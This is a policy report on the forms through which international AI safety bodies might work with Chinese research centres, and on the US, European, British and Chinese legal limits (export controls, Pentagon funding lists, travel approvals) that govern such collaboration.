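It can be unclear whom a member speaks for, even when they serve in a "personal capacity". The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the UN's account of the meeting. Two Americans are on the panel, so an expert can evidently serve without their government's support. But Ukraine, which abstained, objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his close links to Russian institutions and his role in managing a large state-owned bank.

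The panel published a preliminary report on July 1, less than five months after its appointment. It covers seven areas, from AI science to human rights, and warns that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Outsiders can't tell what the Chinese members contributed. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticise the report for smoothing over disagreements and noting only that no member endorses every point. They also object that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts, and has published no declarations of its members' interests. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. A smaller body could easily publish such declarations for all its experts,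 so that the Chinese ones don't face a special test.

A scientific exchange in Singapore in May 2026 brought staff of the Chinese technical centres into much closer contact with the Network's own people. It produced a list of research priorities, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Casper and Mindermann (2026) wrote with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI and more than 100 contributors. Zhou, Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan and Concordia's Brian Tse held five of the 14 places on the steering committee. The other contributors included four people from Shanghai AI Laboratory, two from CAICT, and researchers from Tsinghua and Fudan. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office also contributed, but nobody from the American institute did.

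All of them took part as individuals, a label that fits a Fudan professor better than an employee of CAICT, which belongs to a ministry. Still, the arrangement let Singapore, a Network member, bring Chinese testers and foreign government testers together without the other members having to vote on China. The group also produced a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which are also the Network's next subject. The report compares rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU and describes what developers do in practice. The contributors agreed on what researchers should study, but they did not test any models together, so the exchange can't show whether their results would match.

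### Dialogues and scholars' networks

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together a few dozen scientists and governance experts at most, who usually spend about three days drafting and signing a joint statement. The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that AI development should never cross. In Venice that September, they discussed how to enforce those lines. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), one of their three proposals was for governments to prepare for AI emergencies that could arise at any time. A meeting in Shanghai followed in July 2025.

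The 2026 London declaration is more specific about the danger than earlier statements. Its signatories expect groups with little technical skill to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and think biological misuse will follow soon after. They want governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and get better at evaluating those models. Tsinghua University reported that Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Stuart Russell were among those who signed. Futurism complained that one earlier statement was clear about what governments should do but vague about what the risks were and how they might come about.

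The dialogues have had some traceable effects. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the officials were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. That account may be too favourable, since it appears on the website of FAR.AI, which has close ties to the dialogues. A year later, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cited the 2023 and 2024 statements. In March 2026, the head of the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, led a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI for a joint seminar.

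The 14 rounds of Track 2 talks between Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution, about two a year since 2019, have been more private. CISS mentions them in the same paragraph as the May 2026 agreement between Trump and Xi to start official talks on AI, but does not claim that they led to it. CISS's summary lists no participants or results. Privacy may allow people to speak freely about AI and national security, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the talks worked, which is a serious drawback for a body that must account for its spending to several governments.

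AIR Net, the researchers' network that Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge chair, has more of the people who do the technical work. According to Liu Chao Lab, its 30-member expert group includes Yang Yaodong of Peking University, Huang Minlie of Tsinghua, Lu Chaochao of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wei Kai of CAICT. A foreign institute could therefore meet several potential partners through one network. But 22 of the 30 members work at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong, so AIR Net is better as an introduction to the Chinese field than as a neutral meeting place. Its main publication is the consensus statement on scholars' responsibilities that it issued at its launch in October 2025.

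### Working with one institution

An international organisation can also sign an agreement directly with a Chinese university. The United Nations University (UNU) did this with Tsinghua to create a hub on ethical and responsible AI, which I-AIIG hosts. UNU's rector signed for UNU, and Yang Bin, vice chancellor of the Tsinghua University Council, signed for Tsinghua. According to *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub* (2026), each university provides one of the hub's two coordinators. The universities plan books, a dual master's degree, UN internships and joint studies on monitoring AI risks.

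The agreement shows that an international body does not always need a treaty or a ministry's signature to work with a Chinese institution. It is a less useful guide to safety testing, because I-AIIG is a policy centre and the plans involve no experiments. The hub has also not yet delivered most of its promised products. To use the same model for technical work, a body would need a partner such as the College of AI and an agreement that covered data and computing power as well as publications.

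Scientists have tried closer forms of cooperation in other fields. In 1999 a genome centre in Beijing, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, joined the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA. It took on about 1% of the work, on chromosome 3. The consortium's 2001 paper in *Nature*, *Initial sequencing and analysis of the human genome*, lists 20 groups in six countries and two principles for their cooperation. Centres from any country could join, and all had to release their data quickly and without restrictions.

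Those rules made it easy to admit a newcomer. The Beijing centre had a defined share of the work, the other groups could check its sequence, and it gained no private access because everyone published everything. A joint benchmark on honesty or jailbreak resistance could work the same way, but tests for biological weapons could not, because publishing the questions would be dangerous.

The other precedent is less encouraging. In the mid-1990s the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began exchanges with the Chinese academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. Nancy Prindle described the programme in *The Nonproliferation Review* in 1998. The scientists worked on verifying arms control and on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and in July 1998 they demonstrated equipment for this work at an institute in Beijing. In May 1999 a US House of Representatives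 committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, after which the exchanges ended.

US exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists produced practical work on a danger that both governments recognised, but they ended suddenly once Washington saw such contact as a security risk. AI safety projects could end the same way. A project is more likely to survive an accusation if it involves civilian researchers and the partners have kept a full record of what they shared. It should also be short enough to finish while relations are good.

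### An observer seat in the Network

Before the Network first met in November 2024, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* proposed three levels of membership. Adan, Guest and Araujo wrote the paper for the think tank IAPS.

- Core members would be countries with an established institute. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything that members shared, so they would need strong cybersecurity.
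- Associate members would be countries whose work on AI safety was still at an early stage. They would join working groups and see some of the shared material, but would have no vote.
- Observers could be other governments, international organisations, universities, companies or even individuals. They would give expert advice in particular groups and have no formal part in decisions.

The proposal leaves two ways to include China. The Chinese government could become an associate member, on the grounds that other countries hesitate to work closely with it for political reasons. If members did not want that, they could admit particular Chinese institutions or people as observers. Adan and colleagues suggested Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi as individuals, and I-AIIG, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT as institutions. These would not all be equally suitable, since I-AIIG does no testing and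 CAICT's seat would be hard to distinguish from a government seat, as the proposal partly acknowledges.

Its most practical idea is to start with working groups that dissolve after one project, such as building one kind of test. If a Chinese centre proved a poor partner, the trouble would end with the project, and members would know more the next time they had to decide whether to include an outsider. Such groups would also ease much of the worry about legitimacy, since a place in one expires and confers less status than a permanent seat.

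Adan and colleagues also sorted information by how safe it is to share. An institute can tell others how it was set up, which models it thinks need testing, what counts as an AI incident and what software it uses, all at very low risk. They expected institutes to hold back details of how a model is built and techniques for drawing out its full abilities. Countries that already share intelligence might keep tests that touch on national security among themselves. An observer from Shanghai would mostly see the low-risk material, which might be enough for work on scoring or on keeping logs. Companies may give an institute less access if they know that it passes its results on, so members would have to show them that observers don't receive those results.

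*The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, starts from what each member can contribute. Several of its nine recommendations cover the first months, such as agreeing on a research agenda and meeting perhaps every six months. It also recommends that countries show they have enough expertise and staff before they join, and that members who contribute more time, money and expertise should have a greater say. The Network could use partnerships with bodies such as the OECD and the G20 to reach countries that do not qualify.

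CSIS does not discuss China in its recommendation on membership. If members applied its principle to laboratories, Shanghai AI Laboratory could claim a larger say than some governments in the Network, because it does more testing than they do. The United States, which CSIS wants to lead the Network, would be unlikely to accept that. The IAPS proposal avoids this problem by giving observers no vote, however good their work is. That arrangement is more realistic for Chinese centres, though proof of ability is worth keeping as a condition of entry.

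The Network has not publicly adopted either plan. UK AISI (2026) lists the ten members without mentioning associates or observers. However, non-members have attended meetings. The December 2025 meeting in San Diego included people from industry and "other technical organizations", according to NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI. Industry and civil society groups also attended in Seoul, and individual Chinese experts attended in San Francisco. The Network has no known rules for choosing these guests. A guest has no right to return or to see papers between meetings, and a change of host could end the invitations.

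Formal rules would need someone to administer them. *Safer together*, by the think tank The Future Society, compares three kinds of secretariat for the Network: one that rotates between members, one that stays in a single country, and one inside an international organisation such as the UN or the OECD. An international organisation would give the secretariat more legitimacy and some legal protection, and would make it easier to include countries without an institute. It would also be slower, and might pay less attention to the most advanced AI. The article also recommends contact with non-Western bodies, including an AI centre that China runs with the BRICS countries. The choice of host matters for Chinese laboratories because American politics would affect every application if the secretariat were American.

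Creating observer seats could also cause new disputes. Adan and colleagues warn that applicants may be unhappy with the level they are offered. CnAISDA might object if one of its members received a seat on its own. The Network could reduce that risk by inviting centres to particular projects because of their expertise, and saying so publicly.

### CnAISDA as the counterpart

The most extensive form of participation would make CnAISDA the regular partner of the whole Network. Its known contacts with foreign institutes have so far been mostly meetings. The partnerships that CSIS proposed for the OECD and the G20 could be a model, because they would allow regular contact without membership or a vote.

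Such a partnership would suit members who want a channel to the Chinese government and are willing to say so. Members who agreed to Chinese participation only if the government was not involved would have good reason to refuse.

I-AIIG's Xue Lan, who also helps lead CnAISDA, made a broader request at a side event of the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. He called for "safe zones" where scientists could cooperate on AI safety despite political tensions, and for closer work among national AI safety institutions (I-AIIG, 2026). He also said that excluding researchers because of their nationality goes against the values of science. He did not say who would guarantee such a zone or what would happen if a government accused someone inside it of spying. The nuclear laboratories needed protection in that situation and did not have it.

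### Do these forums change anything?

Sceptics can fairly say that most of these forums produce statements. Five IDAIS meetings have led to several declarations, a reference in a UN agency's report, some friendly conversations with officials and a seminar. None of the accounts shows that a government changed a rule or a company delayed a model because of the meetings. The Singapore exchange has the same limit, which Casper and Mindermann acknowledge. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't help unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

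Supporters reply that scientists must first agree on what they are talking about and know whom to contact. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with the Cold War conferences of scientists that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The comparison is not neutral, because Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which, according to IDAIS, helped host the Venice dialogue. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, offers other evidence that scientific bodies can matter. He argues in CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that panels on climate and biodiversity have helped bring about collective action when they were both credible to scientists and acceptable to governments, and that panels that lose this balance decline.

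It is hard to trace how ideas shared in dialogues influence later work. A year after the Beijing dialogue called for red lines, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework that included its own red lines. The dialogue may have influenced them, but by then AI developers elsewhere were also setting thresholds for dangerous abilities. In September 2026, a few months after the London declaration, the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but no public record connects the agreement to the declaration.

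There is better evidence that the people involved can reach one another. Yao and Zhang helped to found IDAIS, advise on the International AI Safety Report and sat on the Singapore steering committee. Bengio also helped to found IDAIS and sat on that committee, and he chairs the Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Sumaya Nur Adan and Renan Araujo, two of the three people who proposed observer seats for Chinese institutions, later became members of AIR Net alongside researchers from the laboratories they had recommended.

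The same list of names is also a weakness. If Yao and Bengio already meet several times a year, another dialogue between them adds little, while the researchers who write and run the tests may never meet. Singapore did better on this point because it included people such as Pan Xudong of Fudan, who worked on the self-copying study, as well as the famous scientists. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that participants at the summer 2026 meetings generally wanted more independent evaluators besides the government institutes. Adding these evaluators will depend more on researchers who can run tests than on people who sign statements.

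On balance, a new declaration is a poor reason to spend money on a meeting, as sceptics argue, but the contacts made there have value, as supporters argue. An organiser can check whether a meeting led to useful contacts by finding out a year later whether any two participants have shared a dataset, repeated each other's test or exchanged a researcher. If none have, the next meeting needs different guests or a narrower subject.

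### Matching the form to the purpose

A body should choose the lightest form that gives both sides what the task requires, and offer a heavier one only after the lighter one has produced something. The purpose usually decides the matter:

- For a scientific opinion on a draft, invite an expert by name. Find out first whether a government is doing the nominating.
- To learn who works on a subject, join a scholars' network or hold a small workshop, and ask for working researchers as well as directors.
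- To compare test results or build a benchmark, set up a project with one institution and an end date.
- To let outsiders help write common guidance, create observer seats with published criteria. Until these exist, invite centres as guests and ask them for written comments.
- To get a Chinese regulator to act on a result, deal with CnAISDA or the government itself, and call it state participation.

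Suppose the Network's members want to know whether testers in London and Shanghai get the same score for the same AI agent. A joint project could answer this with two teams, one harmless set of tasks and a few months, without a vote on China's membership. Appointing a famous adviser or signing a declaration wouldn't answer it. If the scores differ and the teams find out why, the Shanghai researchers will have findings that belong in the Network's next guidance, and members will have a practical reason to offer the Shanghai laboratory an observer seat.

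## Meeting the legal limits outside China

A joint test between London and Shanghai starts with one team giving the other something, such as a set of tasks, scoring code or access to a model. The export law of the sender's country applies to that transfer. American law often applies too, even if no American takes part, because US export controls cover US-made goods, software and technology anywhere in the world. A British institute that passes on an American tool therefore has to follow them. Details such as who wrote a test or who paid for it can change which rules apply, so a host needs legal advice on its own project.

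### What the Entity List forbids and what it leaves free

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These allow most ordinary software and know-how to go to a Chinese university without a licence, unless the university is on the Entity List. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a listed institution, and BIS will probably refuse it, according to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*. Officials from several departments can add an institution to the list by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote, so a listing is likely to outlast any single research project.

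A listing still allows some contact, because the regulations do not cover published information. Information counts as published when anyone may obtain it and pass it on, for example from a website or at a conference open to the interested public. The regulations also do not cover sending a manuscript to co-authors or conference organisers in order to publish it. Fundamental research is also outside the rules if researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no commercial or national-security restrictions on it. An American can therefore read a listed laboratory's papers, discuss them with the authors and publish a reply.

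US law also treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Explaining an unpublished method aloud can count. The rule does not apply to foreigners with permanent residence in the United States, but it does cover a visiting scholar on a temporary visa.

Export controls on China don't cover most methods for testing chatbots, so explaining one to a visitor from Tsinghua would usually need no licence. A visitor from a listed institution is a harder case, since they may be there to collect information for their employer. It is safest to give such a visitor only what the host could lawfully send to the institution itself.

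### Which centres Commerce has listed

BAAI has been on the Entity List since March 25, 2025. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that BAAI had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. Supplying BAAI now requires a licence for everything the regulations cover, including some foreign products made with American technology, and BIS refuses applications by default.

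BAAI called the listing unjustified, saying that its research is open to the public and that it has taken part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, China Daily). That does not settle the matter, because an institute can publish openly and also work for the military. But BIS did not publish the evidence for its claim, so a foreign partner can't judge how much of BAAI's work the claim covers.

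Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) also added Zhipu, known abroad as Z.AI, and several related companies to the list in January 2025. This could affect a joint project even if Zhipu is not a partner, because Chinese centres often test its models and some of its staff write papers with Concordia AI. Testing the models that Zhipu has released publicly is much simpler than sending the company an unpublished tool.

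Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shanghai AI Laboratory do not appear to have their own entries on the US list, but this could change quickly. By mid-2026 the US government had published no additions since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters learned that officials had approved adding more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek, without announcing it. They delayed the additions to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A project should check the list again before each transfer, and its contract should let either side stop if a partner is listed.

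As published in September 2025, the affiliates rule would automatically extend the restrictions on listed institutions to any organisation of which they own at least half, even if that organisation is not listed (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025). BIS suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) then extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. The extended trade truce between the United States and China ends on the same date, so the suspension may be extended or shortened again.

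If the rule takes effect, BIS will add together the shares held by listed owners, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. A safety start-up in which BAAI owned 30% and another listed institution owned 20% would face restrictions even if it were not listed itself. Control without ownership would not trigger the rule, so BAAI's leadership of the FlagSafe consortium would not in itself restrict Peking University, one of the partners. Anyone planning a project for 2027 should still ask each company or private institute who owns it.

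### The Pentagon's list and American grants

Universities that take money from the US defence department have to check a second list, which Congress created through Section 1286 of a 2018 defence law. It names institutions that the Pentagon considers a risk to American research, but does not determine whether they may receive goods. The July 2026 edition has 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China, including Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, which are new to the list.

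Since the 2026 financial year, the Department of War (the defence department's current name) may not pay a university for fundamental research done with a listed institution or on that institution's equipment, according to the department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*. The Entity List exempts fundamental research, but the funding ban covers it. A team with a Pentagon grant can therefore be barred from working with a Fudan professor even when export law allows it.

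The two lists give quite different results for the candidate centres. In the table, "none known" means no known entry under the institution's own name, though a connected laboratory or company may have one.

| Centre | Entity List | Pentagon's 1286 list |
|---|---|---|
| BAAI | Listed since March 25, 2025 | Not named |
| Tsinghua's IIIS, College of AI and Qingzhi hub | None known | Not named, though Tsinghua's CISS is |
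| Peking University | None known | Not named |
| Fudan University | None known | Named |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | None known | Named |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | None known | Not named |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | None known | Not named, but the Academy is |
| CAICT, Concordia AI and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | None known | Not named |

The Institute of Automation is the least clear case. The Pentagon lists the "Chinese Academy of Sciences and select affiliates" and names ten affiliates, but not this institute. A grant officer could conclude either that the listing does not cover the institute or that the parent academy's entry does. The institute leads the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, so an American university should ask the Pentagon in writing before joining a project there.

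FlagSafe has more serious problems than BAAI's listing alone, because four of its six known partners are on the Pentagon's list: Beihang, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Shanghai Jiao Tong and the Institute of Computing Technology. At Huazhong University, where Alibaba is setting up a joint AI security centre, the list covers only a defence laboratory that works on image processing.

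AAU's *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (2024), a summary for American research universities, notes that the ban applies to defence money and that the Pentagon can grant waivers. A team with only private funding could still work with Fudan. But the Department of War warns that working with someone from a listed institution may harm a researcher's chances of future federal funding. This warning probably discourages more people than the ban does, because few scientists can be sure they will never need a federal grant. The University of Illinois, for example, tells its staff to be extremely cautious about even informal collaboration with listed institutions.

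In August 2026 the department also told 30 American institutions to review their ties with listed organisations, according to ClearanceJobs (2026). On October 19 it announced that the universities concerned had "fully mitigated" the relationships it had identified. China's commerce ministry objected that the United States was forcing its own research institutions to take sides, and promised "necessary steps" in response, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026).

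Americans who want to spend time at a Chinese centre also have to check the Pentagon's list of Chinese talent programmes that it considers a threat. The list includes the Thousand Talents Plan and has a general category for other programmes that meet the criteria in a 2022 science law. The residencies planned at Tsinghua's Qingzhi hub are not on the list. However, an American offered a salary or a title by Tsinghua should have their university check the terms before accepting, since an undisclosed post can cause trouble years later.

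### Europe, Britain, Singapore and visas

The EU requires a licence to send certain sensitive technology abroad, including by e-mail, but exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Since 2023, its research funding programme, Horizon Europe, has excluded Chinese institutions from "innovation actions", which are projects close to a finished product. It can also restrict other calls for proposals to EU members and associated countries to protect the EU's strategic interests. The European Commission has tightened these conditions over time, so applicants need to check the eligibility rules for each call. A Chinese centre that can't join as a partner may still be able to comment on published results.

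British export law also covers knowledge shared by e-mail or in a call. The government's Research Collaboration Advice Team helps universities assess the security risks of foreign partners. Researchers from China may also need clearance under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before coming to Britain to work on certain sensitive subjects, sometimes even for a short visit. Since clearance can take weeks, the organiser of a residency should settle the exact research topic before fixing the dates.

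Singapore is a practical host because it showed in its 2026 research exchange that it is willing to bring Chinese and foreign testers together. But it has its own licensing law for sensitive technology, and a Singaporean institute would still need a US licence to give BAAI an unpublished American tool.

Visa rules can prevent a meeting that export law allows. Since 2020 the United States has refused study and exchange visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it believes support China's military. It does not publish a full list of those institutions, so applicants can't tell in advance whether the rule covers them. Holding a meeting in Singapore or letting people join online avoids the problem. The organisers of the 2026 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main AI conferences, chose Sydney for the main event,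 with smaller ones in Paris and Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026).

### Holding a public workshop

Suppose the Network held a one-day workshop on scoring AI agents, with open registration and all the slides online. A BAAI researcher could attend, speak and ask questions, because everything there would be published information. The organisers would need to keep private demonstrations and unpublished code out of the programme. An American university would also have to make sure no defence grant paid for research with a listed co-organiser. Listening to a talk by someone from Fudan is unlikely to count as joint research, but planning a study together, even informally, might be the start of it.

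Even an open event can go wrong if its organisers apply the wrong sanctions list. NeurIPS did this in March 2026 and provoked a boycott by Chinese scientific societies. The conference handbook, published on March 23, barred submissions from people and institutions under US sanctions. According to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, the text referred to the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, with whom Americans may do almost no business. But the handbook linked to a much broader US database that includes companies such as Megvii and CloudWalk, as The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported. Readers reasonably concluded that everyone in that database was banned.

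The China Computer Federation told researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and to stop working for it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences. Both were serious for NeurIPS because Chinese researchers had presented more papers there than Americans the year before, and Tsinghua had contributed more papers than any other institution.

NeurIPS corrected the link and the text after four days. It apologised, blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never meant to go beyond what the law required. The correction reopened the conference to most of the researchers the link had appeared to exclude, but the boycott continued. The China Association for Science and Technology announced on the same day that it would stop funding travel to the 2026 conference and would not count papers accepted there in its evaluations.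 In April, some Chinese academics refused invitations to help oversee the review of papers.

Organisers can avoid this by naming the exact list that binds them and having a lawyer check every link before they publish the rules. The Entity List would not have required the ban, because authors submit papers to a conference to publish them.

### Sharing a private test set

Sharing unpublished test questions is harder. Evaluators keep questions secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers, but leaving the questions unpublished brings them under the export rules. If the partners also sign a confidentiality agreement, they may lose the exemption for fundamental research.

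Whether a team needs a licence depends on the questions and the recipient. A set of harmless questions about honesty could probably go to Peking University without a US licence, but sending it to BAAI would require one if the set was subject to US rules. Questions about making a dangerous pathogen or breaking into a computer may contain technology that needs a licence for any Chinese recipient. A British or Singaporean team would also have to check its own country's control list.

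The partners can often avoid the transfer. They could agree on a published method, each write their own questions and compare only the scores. The Chinese team could also send its questions to the foreign institute, which would run them and return the results. Chinese rules on what may leave the country would then apply to the questions. If both teams have to use identical questions, they could choose a harmless subject and publish the set after the test. They would do best to agree on publication at the start, since deciding later to publish does not legalise an earlier transfer.

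The partners have to meet other conditions besides the licence. If an American partner has a Pentagon grant, it can't spend that money on work with Fudan on the test set, even if every question is harmless. The partners should also find out whether anyone else owns part of the material. For example, a company may have given questions to a government institute for the institute's own use, without agreeing to let it pass them on.

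### Giving access to an unreleased model

A laboratory that wants an outside centre to test a model before release could send it the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, or let it question the model over the internet. Sending the weights transfers the whole model, and an unreleased model's weights are not published information, so BAAI would need a licence for weights that American rules cover.

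The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have added a licence requirement for the weights of some of the most powerful closed models. BIS never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The general rules and the Entity List still apply.

Online access reveals much less, since the centre sees only the model's answers, but these may contain controlled information if the test covers weapons or hacking. The developer's permission is usually the bigger obstacle. OpenAI does not offer its services in China. Neither does Anthropic, which since September 2025 has also barred organisations abroad that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. These restrictions are contract terms rather than export law, so a foreign institute that broke them could lose the developer's trust even if no government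 objected.

The developers have reason to be cautious, because a safety tester who asks thousands of difficult questions can look much like someone copying a model. In 2026, according to Reuters, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of using Claude's answers to copy its abilities into their own models, and OpenAI warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was targeting its models too. Shanghai AI Laboratory has already published tests of five American models, so a foreign partner should ask how the laboratory obtained access and whether the developers agreed.

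The most practical arrangement is for the Chinese centre to design the test and for a government institute that already has access to run it. The developer would have to approve the test, and the centre would receive only scores that everyone had agreed to publish. The Chinese team would learn less than by probing the model itself, and would have to trust the institute's description of how it ran the test. If the developer did allow the team direct access, a written exception should name the people, the model and the end date.

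A partner might also offer computing power instead of a model. Until November 2026 the American controls on advanced computing mostly concerned shipments of chips and servers. BIS then brought in a rule for foreign data centres that give companies headquartered in China remote access to American chips. The rule requires a licence above roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. A normal evaluation would use far less, but the limit applies to everything a data centre provides to a company, so the data centre's other contracts also matter. A partner should check whether the rule counts a university or a state laboratory as a company. The same rule requires licences to send some advanced chips to Singapore, which could delay a host there that needs new equipment.

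### Do the limits protect anything?

Supporters of these rules argue that knowledge about AI is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. A method for finding a model's most dangerous capability would help a safety institute, but also an army that wanted to use that capability. The Department of War states that the listed institutions have engaged in activities that raise the risk of others misappropriating American research. Former officials and outside analysts think Washington has become too lenient. Philip Luck of CSIS told Reuters that the long gap in new Entity List entries was probably letting American technology reach adversaries.

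The critics' best point is that the lists classify whole institutions. *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026, South China Morning Post) notes that the Pentagon gave no evidence against individual universities when it added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The funding ban applies to Fudan's work on self-copying AI systems just as it would to weapons research. *Threat to US-China partnerships 'damaging for both'*, in Times Higher Education, reports the view that losing such partnerships would hurt both countries.

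According to The Wire China, the NeurIPS episode also strengthened the case in China for a separate research system that does not depend on America. If Chinese safety researchers publish more of their work only at home and in Chinese, foreign institutes will find it harder to learn what they know.

The security argument is convincing for private weapons questions, unreleased weights and unpublished ways of drawing out a model's abilities. It is weak for a benchmark that both sides intend to publish, because the Chinese military could download the result anyway. Unlike export law, the Pentagon's funding ban doesn't make this distinction. The Pentagon could fix part of the problem by using its existing waivers to allow harmless safety projects with listed universities case by case. Until it does, a team that wants to work with Fudan should pay for the project with non-Pentagon money and keep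 records that prove it.

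## Getting permission inside China

A Fudan professor who accepts an invitation to a testing workshop in London needs permission at home as well as a British visa. The university has to approve the trip and usually the talk, and for some AI experts the government has to agree too. Chinese laws on data, espionage, foreign non-profits and technology exports also limit what the professor can share. Published research usually passes these checks easily. It is harder to predict how officials will treat well-known people, unreleased models and work on cyberattacks.

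### From invitation to departure

| Step | Who can refuse | How predictable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the trip | The department, its Party committee or the university's international office; a higher authority for university leaders | Formal procedure, but details differ between universities |
| Release of the passport | The office that keeps it | Routine once the university has approved the trip |
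| Clearance of the paper or talk | The department or the university's confidentiality office | Routine for most open research |
| Extra approval for key AI experts | Government agencies | Unpublished criteria |
| Border control | Government departments that can order an exit ban | Published grounds, but wide discretion |

The invitation letter should state the purpose, the dates and who pays. State Council Order No. 841, in force since September 15, 2026, makes whoever issues such a letter responsible for its accuracy and requires them to help the authorities check it, according to Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). A letter that describes a private negotiation as an academic conference could therefore get the traveller into trouble.

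Chinese public universities generally treat a trip to a conference abroad as official business. Many post the trip's details internally for several days so that colleagues can object. National guidance from 2016 lets universities plan academics' trips separately from the quotas on officials' travel, so an ordinary professor can usually attend more easily than an official. The host should ask the university's international office for its forms and deadlines before writing the invitation letter. Three months' notice is a sensible minimum for a first visit.

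Staff on official trips normally use a special passport for public affairs, which the university or a foreign-affairs office keeps between trips. Some institutions also hold the private passports of senior staff. Song and Guan (2026) write in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* that travelling without the employer's approval is generally an internal disciplinary matter. Border officers enforce a travel ban only if a competent authority has formally imposed one. A university's approval does not protect a traveller from a ban by another authority.

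Managers of publicly funded research bodies can count as public officials, who face stricter rules on private travel and on reporting their families' affairs. Song and Guan say that whether someone counts as an official depends on their duties rather than their type of employer. The director of a state laboratory is therefore likely to need more approvals than the researcher who wrote the test, which is another reason to invite the researcher.

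Universities also check papers and talks for state secrets, and they check sensitive projects more closely. The author often signs a declaration, which a supervisor or department confirms. Since 2024 the state secrets law has also required protection of "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if they leaked. CAICT's unpublished scores for named companies might count as work secrets. A speaker with clearance for one set of slides may refuse to discuss anything else, so a host who wants a frank discussion of a particular result should ask for it in the invitation.

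Foreign researchers who visit China face checks too. Order No. 841 lets the authorities bar a foreigner for one to five years for false statements in a visa application. It also requires them to enforce entry bans on people on China's sanctions lists.

### Travel limits on AI experts

The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2025 the Chinese authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but did not ban such trips. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring certain AI experts at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval for any foreign travel. Officials choose these experts by their importance to the country rather than only by their rank or employer, according to the Bloomberg report as carried by The Straits Times (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*).

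By September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) adds that officials plan to expand the list over time. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to requests for comment.

The limits on companies are new, but Beijing has restricted travel by prominent university researchers for years, so a university post doesn't guarantee that someone can travel. The government does not publish its list of restricted people, so a foreign host can't check whether a researcher is on it, and the researcher may not want to explain a refusal by e-mail.

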